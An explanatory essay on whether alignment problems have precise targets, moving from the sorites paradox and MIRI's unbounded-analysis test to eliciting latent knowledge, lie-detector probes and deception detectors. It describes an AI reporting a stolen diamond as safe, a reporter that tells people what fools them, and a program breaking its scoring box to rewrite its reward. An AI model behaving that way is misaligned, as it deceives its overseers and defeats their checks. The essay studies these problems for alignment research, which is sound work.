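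One response relies on precisifications, exact definitions that would each be a reasonable way to sharpen a vague term. For "heap", they might be "at least 50 grains", "at least 1,000 grains" and "at least 10,000 grains". According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. A million grains make a heap, three grains do not, and 500 grains are a borderline case. The paradox fails because every precisification has a point at which one grain makes the difference, though that point varies.

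The main rival is the epistemic theory, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this theory "heap" has a sharp boundary, but nobody knows where it is. Whether 500 grains make a heap would then be an underdetermined problem, with an exact answer that no available evidence reveals, instead of a problem with no answer. So how we classify a borderline case depends partly on an unresolved dispute in philosophy. The dispute hardly matters to someone who has to deliver a heap, since a million grains is a safe choice on either theory.

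Many cases that look vague are merely hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry can settle, from relative ones, which are unknowable only by a particular method. Whether someone is over 180 centimetres tall may be a relative case for an onlooker judging by eye, since a tape measure would settle it. Whether a man of exactly 180 centimetres is "tall" is an absolute case, because no measurement would settle it. The entry treats the vast majority of borderline cases as relative, so it is worth looking for a method that would settle a question before concluding that it has no answer.

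### Would unlimited computation solve it?

The best-known test for whether a problem lacks a precise target comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) divides the open problems of AI into two types. Researchers know how to solve the first type in principle but need a practical method. They could not solve the second type even by brute force on a computer as large as Jupiter.

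Chess is the standard example of a problem that we know how to write a program to solve, given unlimited computing power. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by examining every legal continuation of the game. The rules stop a game from going on forever, so the search is finite, though far too long to run in practice. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. *Unbounded analysis*, a page on the Alignment Forum, concludes that someone who cannot write a program to solve a problem, even with unlimited computing power, is "in some sense confused" about the work to be done.

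MIRI also gives an example of a program that nobody knows how to write, even for the Jupiter-sized computer. The program would control some factories and laboratories, and its only goal would be to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Researchers do know how to write a program that answers questions about pictures, if an indestructible box asks the questions and scores the answers. That program treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the answers that they predict will score best.

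The box makes the problem solvable because it supplies a score. The program doesn't have to interpret the contents of its hypotheses, as long as each one predicts a number. The world supplies no such number for diamond, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms inside its model of the world, and keep finding them after the model changed to represent atoms as made of smaller things. The box must also be indestructible, because if the program could break it open, the plan with the highest score would probably be to do so and rewrite the score.

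A "yes" on this test is strong evidence that a problem is precise, as long as the program solves the intended problem and not a substitute such as "make the box print a high number". A "no" is much harder to interpret, because at least three things other than imprecision can cause it.

The most important is a lack of information. No amount of computation will recover the weight of one parcel from the combined weight of two, or the shape of Gordon and colleagues' drums from their sound. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty with a version of the test that includes data. It argues that computing power and data are both becoming cheap, so the hard parts of alignment are those that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. This handles the parcels if "data" includes weighing them separately. But the drums show that the kind of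 data matters more than the quantity, since the listener already has infinitely many frequencies and more listening adds nothing. If unlimited data means data of every kind, including a photograph of the drum, the problem becomes trivial, but it is no longer the problem of working out the drum's shape from its sound.

Undecidable problems such as the halting problem also fail the test, even though it is clear what halting means. This result depends on what "unlimited" covers. *Unbounded analysis* sometimes allows hypercomputation, which is hypothetical computing beyond the ability of any ordinary computer. A machine that could finish infinitely many steps would solve the halting problem by running the program and seeing whether it ever stopped, but it still couldn't weigh the parcels.

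The remaining cause is that people may know exactly what they want but not have thought of a method. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that writing a chess program takes the idea of searching a tree of possible moves as well as a definition of checkmate. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position the way each step of a calculation follows from the last. Chess would have failed the test in Poe's day, even though its rules were perfectly clear. The diamond problem could be similar, since its target is fairly exact and the missing part is a way to locate that target in a model of the world.

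A commenter on johnswentworth's post raises a different worry, that some failures appear only when an algorithm has unlimited computation. johnswentworth replies that removing a limit cannot make a problem harder, since every solution to the original problem is still allowed, and that if one algorithm goes wrong at enormous scale, researchers can use another. This is correct if only the person solving the problem gets the extra computation. In alignment, the AI system that the person is trying to understand may get it too, which would change the problem itself.

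### Would a fully informed judge recognise a solution?

Another way to look for a target is to ask whether a judge with every relevant fact and unlimited time to think would know if a proposed solution was right.

This separates having a standard from being able to apply it, which Simon's first mark of a well-structured problem combines. Factoring 8,051 into primes may take a while, but anyone shown 83 × 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. In the halting problem, a judge who knew whether the program would ever stop could mark any answer right or wrong, although no computer program could do this in every case. Both problems pass, but "Write the best novel" does not, at least on the face of it. Two judges could know every word of every possible novel, and how every reader would respond, and still disagree about whether comedy should count for as much as tragedy.

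A problem can pass this test without having a solution. For example, a judge can correctly reject all eight colourings of the three-country map, so that problem passes even though it is overconstrained.

It is also easy to cheat by building the answer into the judge. The test is informative only when someone can say what facts the judge would use and how they would bear on the verdict. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who claims that a chess program should evaluate "the ideal goodness of each move" and represents this quantity with a Greek letter, without explaining what determines it. A programmer could write the parts that display the board and accept moves, using random numbers for goodness, but could not write the part that computes the goodness itself. A judge who "just knows" the goodness of a move is no better than the Greek letter. For chess, one can replace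 both with an explicit standard, namely whether the player can force a win, a draw or neither from the resulting position.

Another weakness of real judges is that their standards can change while they look. In Simon's account, requirements come to mind during the design, and a finished building may satisfy everything the architect remembers to check while violating something settled earlier. A client might sincerely approve such a house on sight, but could have judged it differently after seeing the alternatives in another order. That would suggest that the client is partly creating the standard while judging, instead of applying one that already existed.

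A practical version of the test is to give several people the same facts and see whether they reach the same judgment. Lasting disagreement suggests that there is no common rule, although some of the judges may be reasoning badly. Agreement is weaker evidence of a common rule than it looks, because people with similar backgrounds may share a prejudice.

### Do reasonable definitions agree on the cases that matter?

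When a term is vague, researchers can write down several reasonable precise definitions and check whether they all give the same answer. If a supplier's pile of sand is a heap under every definition, no one needs to choose between them. But whether 500 grains make a heap depends on which definition is chosen, and no further facts about the sand will settle it.

A plan can even come with a guarantee that holds for every definition. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the builder–breaker game, gives the example of quantilizers. A quantilizer is an AI system that takes a trusted source of actions, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of them, rather than always taking the action with the highest score. Because the choice is restricted to 1% of the original probability, any action becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. So if the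 trusted source leads to catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000.

A stricter or looser definition of "catastrophe" changes the starting figure of one in a million but not the factor of 100. The essay argues that leaving the term broad is an advantage, because every extra assumption about its meaning is another chance to be wrong. The guarantee still requires the trusted source to be safe under every definition that matters, which someone has to establish.

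The test's weak point is that "reasonable" is itself vague. For example, "at least 20 grains" may be a borderline case of a reasonable definition of a heap. If so, the claim that 30 grains make a heap on some reasonable definitions but not on others is borderline too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Rory Collins argues that supervaluationism fails to account for it. In practice, the objection matters less when a case is far from every candidate boundary. A million grains make a heap whether or not the 20-grain definition is reasonable.

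Definitions can also all agree on a case and be wrong about it. All the definitions of "heap" suggested so far count grains, so a million grains is a heap under all of them. But a million grains, each half a millimetre across, would form a line 500 metres long if laid end to end, and nobody would call that a heap. Mahtani's version avoids this mistake by specifying that the million grains are suitably arranged. Whoever writes the definitions may not think of every such condition, especially if an unusual arrangement has never come up.

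The result also depends on which cases matter. An ordinary supplier has no reason to lay the sand in a line, but a system that searched for the easiest way to satisfy the definition might do so. In worst-case alignment, the breaker can choose any plausible case, including one where the definitions conflict. A concept that is clear enough for everyday use may therefore be too vague for a worst-case guarantee. To show that it is too vague, the breaker needs both a disputed case and a story in which the training method leads to it.

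### Can a known hard problem be reduced to it?

The remaining test is for computational difficulty. If researchers can reduce a known hard problem to a new one, as in the proof about checking warehouse agents, the new problem is at least as hard.

3-SAT is easy to reduce to the halting problem. Given a 3-SAT puzzle, one can write a program that tries every assignment of true and false, stops if one satisfies all the clauses, and otherwise runs forever. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts could tell whether the puzzle has a solution, so the halting problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Turing's result is much stronger, since 3-SAT is decidable and he proved that the halting problem is not.

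Failing to find a reduction shows very little. Nobody has reduced 3-SAT to factoring, and there is reason to doubt that anyone could. A number's list of prime factors is a short proof of the answer to a question like "does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000?", whether the answer is yes or no. If a question with such proofs were NP-hard, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists do not expect. But this does not make factoring easy. People believe it is hard on ordinary computers mainly because long efforts to find a fast method have failed. A proof that it is hard would prove that P and NP are different.

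A reduction from one problem to another requires a precise target for both. To solve 3-SAT by reducing it to "write the best novel", one would have to know that the best novel would reveal whether the 3-SAT instance has a solution, but nothing determines which novel is best. A vague task can still be computationally hard. For example, the task could be to write "a good novel whose first page lists the prime factors of this 617-digit number". Every reasonable definition of a good novel leaves the factoring requirement unchanged, so the task is at least as hard as factoring that number.

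Reductions also measure only computation, so they give no sign that the data are too thin.

### The tests applied

The table gives the results for the halting problem, factoring and "write the best novel". None of these is short of data, so the table also includes a problem that is, recovering a drum's shape from its sound.

| Problem | Would unlimited computation solve it? | Would an informed judge recognise a solution? | Do reasonable definitions agree? | Does a known hard problem reduce to it? |
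|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | No, unless the machine could finish infinitely many steps | Yes | Yes, there is only one | Yes, for example 3-SAT |
| Factoring | Yes, by trying every possible divisor | Yes, by multiplying and checking that the factors are prime | Yes, there is only one | None known |
| "Write the best novel" | No, because there is no rule for ranking the candidates | No, informed judges could still disagree | No | No, because the correct output is not fixed |
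| Shape of a drum from its sound | No, because two shapes can fit the same data | Yes, if the judge has seen the drum | Yes, there is only one | Not relevant, because the data are what is missing |

Factoring is the only one of the four that unlimited computation would solve. To factor a number, a program can divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. That takes at most 88 divisions for 8,051 but around 10<sup>308</sup> for a 617-digit number.

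The halting problem and the drum have the same results in the middle two columns, and both fail the first test on any ordinary computer. They differ in whether the data determine the answer. A program and its input completely determine whether the program halts, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program and input. A drum's frequencies, however, do not determine its shape. The direct way to show that a problem is underdetermined is to produce two cases with the same data and different right answers, as Gordon and colleagues did for the drum. The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair, because they give the same answers on every simple scene.

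The problem of finding the best novel has no precise target, so more computing power would not solve it. An unlimited computer could list every text of 200,000 words, about 10<sup>940,000</sup> of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If there is a best novel of that length, it is on the list, but the computer would have no way to pick it out. A programmer could supply a rule, such as predicted sales or the votes of a panel of critics, but these rules would select different books.

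"Write a good novel" is vague, but under almost any reasonable definition *Middlemarch* qualifies and a telephone directory doesn't, and authors have succeeded at the task without settling on a definition. "Write the best novel" requires comparing excellent novels, where reasonable definitions disagree most. With other vague goals too, asking for something good enough often leaves room for a solution that meets every definition, while asking for the maximum pushes the search towards cases where the answer depends on the definition.

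## Whether "what the model really knows" is defined

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) depends on the word "know", which has no agreed definition for neural networks. The word is vague in the way "heap" is, and this matters only if its meaning is unclear in the cases that decide whether a method works.

### A rule without a definition

Christiano and colleagues begin with a model that a developer would train anyway, without regard for honesty. A solution to ELK consists of a modified version of that model that can also answer questions in ordinary language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The modified model must run about as fast as the original and do about as well on the original task, which can be checked by timing it and running it on test data. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another, and this requirement is hard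 to check.

They write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, and they don't expect one until someone has solved the problem. Until then, they rely on people to judge whether a model knew better, and they list features that together would be strong evidence that it did.

Suppose a plan for the SmartVault makes a mechanical arm take the diamond off its pedestal and put a glass copy in its place. The AI correctly predicts that the video will show a sparkling stone, but tells the owner that the diamond is still there. The listed features apply as follows:

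1. The question is plainly about something in the outside world. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is about a physical object, and it means the same thing here as in the training scenes.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" are opposites, whereas two estimates of the diamond's weight might differ by less than anyone's uncertainty about it.
3. The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand. Without a copy, a stolen diamond leaves an empty pedestal on camera.
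4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about imaginary thefts, and it answers correctly whenever people can tell what happened.
5. The fact matters to the AI's original task. To predict the video, it often has to work out where the diamond is.
6. Something in the AI's computation tracks the fact, and the AI predicts better because of it.
7. The same thing helps in this particular scene. The AI's prediction is more accurate in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would be if the diamond were still there.

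The last feature is hard to apply because a perfect copy makes the video look the same with or without the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare the real world with "some kind of counterfactual", and the result depends on which one. If the arm had put down the copy but failed to lift the diamond, the camera would have shown two stones and the AI's prediction would have been wrong, so the scene has the feature. If the arm had never moved, the camera would have shown one stone and the prediction would have been right, so the scene doesn't have it. The first comparison seems better because it keeps the plan the same and changes only what happens to the diamond, but the list doesn't specify which comparison to use. Other researchers have since tried to use causal models to define the target of ELK exactly.

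Christiano and colleagues do not intend the list of features as a definition. They allow that the features may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to know something in the intuitive sense. They also have no general way to test whether a given model has these features.

### Why vagueness might not matter yet

Christiano and colleagues argue that they can make progress anyway by restricting the problem to "narrow" ELK. This covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly robbery, but it is unclear whether replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is, so a method can handle that case badly and still solve narrow ELK.

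They then observe that every method they know of fails on clear cases. For example, a human simulator says the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person, even when the question is simple and the AI understands the theft well. A definition that settled the unclear cases would therefore not fix any of these methods. Finding a method that fails only on unclear cases would already be a lot of progress.

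This is a good argument for starting work without a definition. The breaker needs only one example, and can choose one that would count as a failure on any sensible meaning of "know". But to claim a solution, the builder has to show that no clear failure exists for any plausible model, and human judgment about individual stories cannot establish that. The vagueness is therefore harmless while every proposal fails, but it will matter when one appears to succeed. Christiano and colleagues seem to accept this, since they would call a method with no clear failures "a very promising step" and not a solution.

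The argument also requires that, in the clear cases, it is clear both what happened to the diamond and what the model knew about it. Asking only narrow questions makes it clear what happened to the diamond, but does much less to clarify what the model knew.

### Chairs, strawberries and miasma

Christiano and colleagues test the narrow version on several borderline cases. In one, based on the ship of Theseus, an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the answer should be yes. If someone has replaced it piece by piece, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

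In another example, an AI makes a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the AI does not have to get that question right, but it should be right about where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, whereas the object on the plate has no such history.

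In both cases Christiano and colleagues replace a question about what to call something with a question about why it looks the way it does. This works well because "did anyone interfere with the chair?" is much clearer than "is it the same chair?"

It works less well for miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose the AI knows about viruses and its owners believe in miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that the owners use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should answer that it was not miasma. But they would not accept any case about miasma as a counterexample, because the concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

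That is reasonable for someone who already knows about viruses. But a doctor who believed in miasma would have thought "is there miasma in this room?" was a clear question about the world. So people cannot always tell whether their questions are narrow. Some present-day concepts could look as mistaken as miasma to an AI that understands the world much better, and people would not know to leave them out of their questions.

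### Whether narrow answers would keep people safe

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare keeping people safe to guarding the diamond. If AI systems protect people and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. In a future that is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so if that is a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

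Narrow ELK allows the model to say anything in a borderline case, including that everyone is fine, so an owner who wants to reject every unclear plan must first find out which plans are unclear. Asking about causes also helps here. People might look happy on camera because they are happy, or because the camera is pointing at a video, the people are actors, or tiny computers control their neurons. In all but the first case, someone has taken extra steps to make the scene look normal. The model doesn't have to explain how, and can even attribute the result to chance, as long as it doesn't say that people look happy for the usual reasons.

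Small interventions can escape this check. If machines in Bob's brain influence which number he picks when someone asks for a random one, Christiano and colleagues do not expect narrow ELK to reveal it, because people had no explanation for his choice beyond randomness. By contrast, if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the usual explanation, that he answered from what he learned at school, would be clearly false. Over years, many small influences like the one on Bob's random number might change what a person wants. Christiano and colleagues recognise that human development could go badly wrong without anything looking wrong to the people involved. They treat this as a separate problem, but their claim that narrow answers suffice depends on solving it.

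### Concepts with no counterpart in the model

Miasma is a human concept that does not fit the world. Even a human concept that does fit can have no counterpart inside an AI. This is called ontology mismatch, where a model describes the world in concepts that do not line up with human ones.

The simplest mismatches between how a person and an AI represent the world are easy to translate. An owner might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI records what is at every point in space. A program can search those points for the diamond and check which of the owner's options includes that location. Christiano and colleagues think real mismatches are unlikely to be this simple. An AI might predict events from principles about how ideas spread through society, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about models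 whose workings contain nothing that people would recognise as a concept.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the owner and the AI as each reasoning with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator computes each of the owner's variables as some function of the AI's. Its authors admit in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and not even a reason to expect that the functions exist.

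This matters more than the missing definition of "know", because it concerns what an honest answer would be. The right function could exist and merely be complicated, in which case the target is clear and finding it is a technical problem. The AI's variables could also lack the necessary information, in which case the AI doesn't know the answer and there is no hidden knowledge to extract. For instance, an AI that sorts stones only by how they reflect light may have no information that distinguishes diamonds from good imitations.

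Several functions may fit equally well but give different answers. Suppose an AI predicts protests from the way slogans spread, and someone asks whether a crowd is angry. One translation could return yes when the slogans demand punishment, and another when their pattern usually comes before violence. The two might give the same answer for every protest that people have described but different answers for a new one. If nothing in the model or in the human concept favoured either translation, there would be no fact about which is honest.

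Christiano and colleagues hope that the right correspondence would be recognisable. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program, along with software that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules by ordinary science, but with the program running in front of them, they might work out within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday things. Their understanding might suddenly "click into place".

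This applies the test of the fully informed judge to translations. The test is encouraging because people who understand both the program and the world seem able to tell a good match from a bad one. But a feeling of recognition is not a standard, and it can be mistaken, since the human simulator gives exactly the answers that people find convincing. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model, but they don't have such a description.

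They can still set the unclear mismatches aside for now, because the methods they have considered already fail on mismatches where the intended translation is obvious, and these are easy to construct. If someone found a method that worked on those, the next step would be to look for a case where the right behaviour is unclear.

### Whether language models have beliefs

The other doubt is whether language models have beliefs. If they don't, it is never clear that a model "knew" better, even when the facts about the diamond are plain.

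Some researchers argue that a language model only predicts which words follow other words, so saying it knows something is like saying Wikipedia knows where Burundi is. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, and they consider whether models do this a largely empirical question.

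Their own experiments show how hard the question is to answer. They tested two kinds of probe, a small separate model that uses a language model's internal values to classify statements as true or false. The first kind, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced, is trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. On LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, these probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original statements and on negated statements about companies raised this to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

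The second kind, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues designed it to look for a score that behaves like a probability. For each statement and its negation, with scores p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup>, training minimises

(1 − p<sup>+</sup> − p<sup>−</sup>)² + min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)².

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so the probe can't score everything at ½. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both goals almost perfectly, but were right only 50–57% of the time. They had learned to detect the word "not", and at one layer of the network they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01.

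A better design might avoid that mistake, but there is a more general problem. Take any property P, such as "people commonly believe it". For every statement x,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" passes this consistency test just as well as "true" does. Labels don't fully separate the two either, because people can label only statements whose truth they already know.

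These measurement failures show that the data don't fully determine what a probe will find, but they leave open whether the model has a belief to find. Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe might not be reading beliefs, because information counts as a model's belief only if the model itself uses it. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about shares could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts would not be what the uncle believes.

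*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for counting something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that if the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it represents the negation as false. It should be uniform, with truth represented in the same way across subjects. Finally, the model should use it. For example, if researchers reverse the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

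All four standards are matters of degree. There is weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that models seem to represent truth differently in affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation does well on the four standards, it would not be very useful to say that language models have beliefs. They also make uniformity depend on the available methods, since a representation that looks scattered today may look uniform with better tools. That suits a standard of usefulness, but it means the verdict could change while the model stays the same.

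ELK requires less than this. Christiano and colleagues' features concern one fact in one situation. The model must track that fact and benefit from doing so, but it need not represent truth uniformly. A model that stored every fact in a different way could still clearly have the information that the diamond is gone; it would only be harder to train a reporter for it.

### When beliefs are indeterminate

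Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI requires more than a list of the concepts active inside it. The same concepts, "kill" and "humans", would be active in a system representing "kill humans" and in one representing "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system treats a statement as a goal or as a description of the world. Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of "thought logging", a running record of what an AI believes, wants and considers probable.

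Chalmers also grants that "belief" and "desire" are crude, vague terms from everyday psychology and that researchers may need to design better ones. The new terms could apply even to very simple systems. For example, a thermostat might represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, whether or not it has a mind. This suggests that ELK researchers can study what an AI represents without first settling whether it really believes anything. But different technical terms could lead to different answers about whether an AI knew something, so stating the problem would include choosing which terms to use.

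Chalmers traces the project back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone given all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what he believes, desires and means. ELK is nearly the same problem for an AI whose every internal number is available. Lewis's question is not guaranteed to have a single answer. A listener can look at two drums that sound the same, because a drum has a shape apart from its sound. But if two interpretations fitted every physical fact about Karl equally well, there might be no further fact to decide between them. The problem would then have no precise target, rather than being merely underdetermined.

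No one has proved that language models are like this. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), all viable theories in two major families imply that language agents have beliefs. One family identifies beliefs with certain dispositions, and the other with whatever best explains a system's behaviour. On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account, a system without conscious experience could at most be a borderline believer.

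The most direct evidence is in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that these predictions generally improve as capability increases. This makes it hard to argue that talk of a model's beliefs is always meaningless, but it doesn't rule out borderline cases. In worst-case alignment, the breaker may also choose a plausible model whose beliefs are less orderly.

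Researchers who build lie detectors already meet such cases, because they need examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model believes the same thing in both contexts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest answer. They consider claims about current models' beliefs difficult to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

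Role-play makes it harder to define what a model believes, because it is not obvious whether that should mean the character's view or the view the model would give otherwise. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested could not reliably identify the falsehoods.

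In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Detectors that used internal values or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that show up there. The other detectors fail even where researchers have good evidence of what a model believes, so an unclear target cannot fully explain their failure.

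### Five definitions of knowledge

Philosophers usually take knowledge to require more than belief, but they disagree about what else it requires. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The table applies these definitions to the SmartVault AI in the scene with the glass copy.

| Definition | What it requires of the model | Does the AI know that the diamond is gone? |
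|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes the fact and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | Almost certainly not, since no real system believes every consequence of its beliefs |
| Justified true belief | It believes the fact, and its reasoning is at least partly interpretable | Only if someone can follow the reasoning |
| Knowledge as basic | The fact is in its "knowledge bank" | Unclear, because it may have no such component |
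| Intellectual virtue | It believes the fact purely because it aims at truth | Arguably not, because its training rewarded accurate video |
| Predictive accuracy | It believes the fact, and the relevant consequences are probably true as well | Probably |

The definitions can also disagree about simple facts. Fierro and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3 whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly said yes. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. Under the first definition, the model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know this under the second definition, because it could explain its answer step by step, and under the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

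Experts disagree about which definition of knowledge to use. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. The survey is from 2024, so the answers are about much weaker models than today's.

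On several definitions of knowledge, including the most popular one, the AI arguably doesn't know that the diamond is gone, so the SmartVault may not be a clear case of an AI knowing something. On those definitions, a reporter that output "the diamond is safe" would not contradict anything the AI knows, and ELK would be trivially easy for the opaque systems it is meant to deal with.

The best reply is that ELK does not need the philosophers' concept of knowledge, so the wording of the problem is more open to dispute than the problem itself. An owner who loses a diamond cares whether the AI had the information and used it to predict the video, regardless of its motives or how obscure its reasoning was. Christiano and colleagues' features mostly describe having and using information in this way. "Information that the model uses" is also vague in some cases, as the problem of choosing a counterfactual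 showed, but applying it to the glass copy gives the intended answer, whereas applying "knowledge" may not.

### Questions to which the model has no answer

Narrow ELK sets aside questions with no clear answer, but in practice a method would need to detect them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods can detect such questions.

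Canavan and colleagues studied ways of getting accurate answers from a language model without correct labels for the target task. Some methods, such as contrast-consistent search, use no labels at all. Others train on an easier task, such as comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the results carry over to a harder one. The team also tried combining these approaches and pooling the predictions of many probes.

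The test that bears most directly on ill-defined questions used Llama 3.1 70B and mixed two kinds of statement. Half of the test concerned solutions to school mathematics problems, some correct and some incorrect. The rest was political claims about what ought to be done, typical of either liberals or conservatives. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

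Canavan and colleagues measured each method's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct mathematical solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Some methods scored above 0.8. They also measured relative confidence, the share of the overall variation in scores that comes from the mathematics rather than the political claims. It would be close to 100% if every political claim received the same middling score, and 50% if scores varied equally on both. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%. Even when a method could sort right from wrong in mathematics, its scores varied almost as much on political claims with no agreed answer.

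In the other tests, the methods often detected whatever feature stood out most. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than two. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

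Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic, and that some methods could separate the two just by detecting which dataset a statement came from. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model. They also assume that the political claims are unanswerable. Some philosophers think that claims about what ought to be done are true or false. Whether or not they are, a model could have a settled view on them, so a high score might reflect a real opinion rather than misplaced confidence.

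Even with those reservations, the result is a problem for narrow ELK. An owner can avoid asking about politics, but can't tell from the wording of "is the diamond still there?" whether that question has a clear answer. That depends on facts the owner may be unable to see, such as whether someone is halfway through replacing the diamond's atoms. Unless the model can signal that a familiar question no longer has a clear answer, the owner will get a confident "yes" and have no reason to doubt it.

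## What blocks eliciting knowledge once the target is defined

Even if everyone agreed on what it means for an AI to believe something, training it to report its beliefs could still be impossible, either because the available feedback does not single out an honest reporter or because finding one takes too much computation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty exactly and prove results about the limits of feedback. Their theorems do not address the computational difficulties.

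### An exact definition of honesty

Friedl and colleagues describe an AI and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows that show what directly influences what. The variables describe the environment, the AI's decisions, and the reward it gets in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the AI has that variable's value when it decides. To represent a change in the world, such as a jammed wind gauge at a weather station, one changes only the probabilities of the variables it affects.

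In the SmartVault, let Y be whether the diamond is in place. The AI receives the video and a log of everything the machinery did, and gives an answer, D. People watch the video and make their own best guess, E. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. Y does not directly affect the reward, because people cannot observe Y and so cannot base the reward on it. This is the sense of "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge".

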